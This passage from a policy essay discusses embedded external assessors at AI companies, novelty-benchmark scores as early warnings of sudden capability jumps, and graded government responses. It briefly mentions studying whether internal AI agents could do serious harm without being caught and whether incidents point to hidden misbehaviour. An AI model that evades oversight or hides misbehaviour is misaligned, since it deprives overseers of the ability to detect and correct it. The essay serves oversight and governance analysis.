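Other proposals could work without new laws. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies. It also recommends that companies and governments agree on emergency procedures in advance, which would make up for some of the time lost when a warning comes late. METR proposes working with developers to publish evidence on whether internal incidents point to worse hidden misbehaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research.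 Charnock and colleagues' 90-day schedule for benchmark scores would add a regular public measurement.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

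These terms are better than some earlier ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The veto could still have mattered, because a reviewer who knows that a company can block a review has a reason to soften it.

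An embedded assessor could see a jump while a model is still internal, perhaps on the same day as the staff. But if OpenAI got publication delayed by even two weeks, the delay would use up all the time in the illustration above. Assessors need a way to tell a government immediately, before they have agreed on the wording of a public report.

External reviewers also depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic requires its reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and excludes organisations whose success depends entirely on working with AI developers. These rules reduce financial pressure, but reviewers still need the company to give them access. METR now covers both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect judgements about two leading developers at once.

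An assessor's warning doesn't oblige a company to act. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from management, receive the decision, but they must approve the report only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks.

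### Preparing without a signal

Because most preparations take longer than the likely warning, there is a strong case for starting some of them now. Waiting for a signal makes sense only if the response is quick or early action is expensive. A simple rule is to act early when:

```
chance of danger × damage prevented > cost of acting early
```

Suppose a company needs 33 weeks to build a safeguard, and a signal would give it eight weeks' warning of a danger. If it waits for the signal to start building, the public is exposed for 25 weeks. Suppose the danger would cause $100 million in damage in that time. A safeguard that costs $5 million is then worth building early if the chance of the danger arising is above 5%. Holding back a useful product might prevent the same damage but cost $80 million, so the chance would have to be above 80% to justify it.

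Better security, logs of what AI agents do and agreed emergency contacts resemble the cheaper option. They are useful even if the expected jump never comes, because models already pose some of the same dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned AI that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A company that takes this possibility seriously can't rely on seeing a gradual rise first.

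Restrictions do harm that is harder to undo. Defenders lose access to a model that could find flaws in their software, and researchers lose help with legitimate work in biology. A government might also write rules for the wrong danger and find them difficult to change.

Anthropic also argues against one company stopping alone. If careful developers pause while others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. The argument has some force, but if every developer relies on it, nobody stops. It applies mainly to halting development, because a company can test its models more often or warn the makers of vulnerable software without falling far behind its rivals.

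### What a novelty score could set in motion

A novelty benchmark doesn't identify a particular danger, so a sudden rise in scores is mainly a reason to look for dangerous abilities. The responses below are one possible arrangement.

| Evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One developer's model rises clearly above the floor | Repeat the test with a second harness, and test the model for hacking, biology and research ability within two weeks |
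| A second developer's model does so within a month | Test monthly, and have governments ask all leading developers about their internal models |
| Tests for a particular danger confirm a large gain | Strengthen security, warn those at risk and consider limits on release |

In summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered the first response on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 the second on 24 July. Officials could then have asked OpenAI about its internal models two weeks before the company published its own warning about Astra. OpenAI might have had nothing to report yet, because it based that warning on tests from only a few days before publication. But on a monthly schedule, officials would have asked again in August, before Astra's release.

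Anthropic's policy once had a similar first step, a checkpoint based on a model's ability to act and spread autonomously. Reaching it prompted more tests and faster work on safeguards but did not automatically impose stricter rules. More false alarms are acceptable at a checkpoint like this because an unnecessary round of testing does far less harm than an unnecessary ban.

A high novelty score alone would not justify stopping a training run, blocking a release or declaring that a model had reached a danger level, because a new harness or practice on similar puzzles can raise the score. Even a real gain in learning unfamiliar games does not show whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Officials would need evidence from tests designed for that danger, or from the model's ordinary use.

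A low score is an even weaker reason to relax precautions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed a simulated network attack. A rule that exempted models scoring below 5% from further testing would have exempted GPT-5.5.

Heavy penalties tied to a score would also damage the test. A developer could choose a harness that makes its model look weaker, or stop giving ARC Prize pre-release access. A milder first response would leave developers with less to gain by hiding the result. Rules should fix the harness in advance and require testers to report any change to it.

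Outsiders get most novelty scores when companies release models, so if Anthropic's pause in general releases lasts longer, public scores could stay flat while internal models improve. A safety rule triggered by these scores would work during a pause only if developers also ran the benchmark on their internal models and reported the results to a regulator or an embedded assessor.
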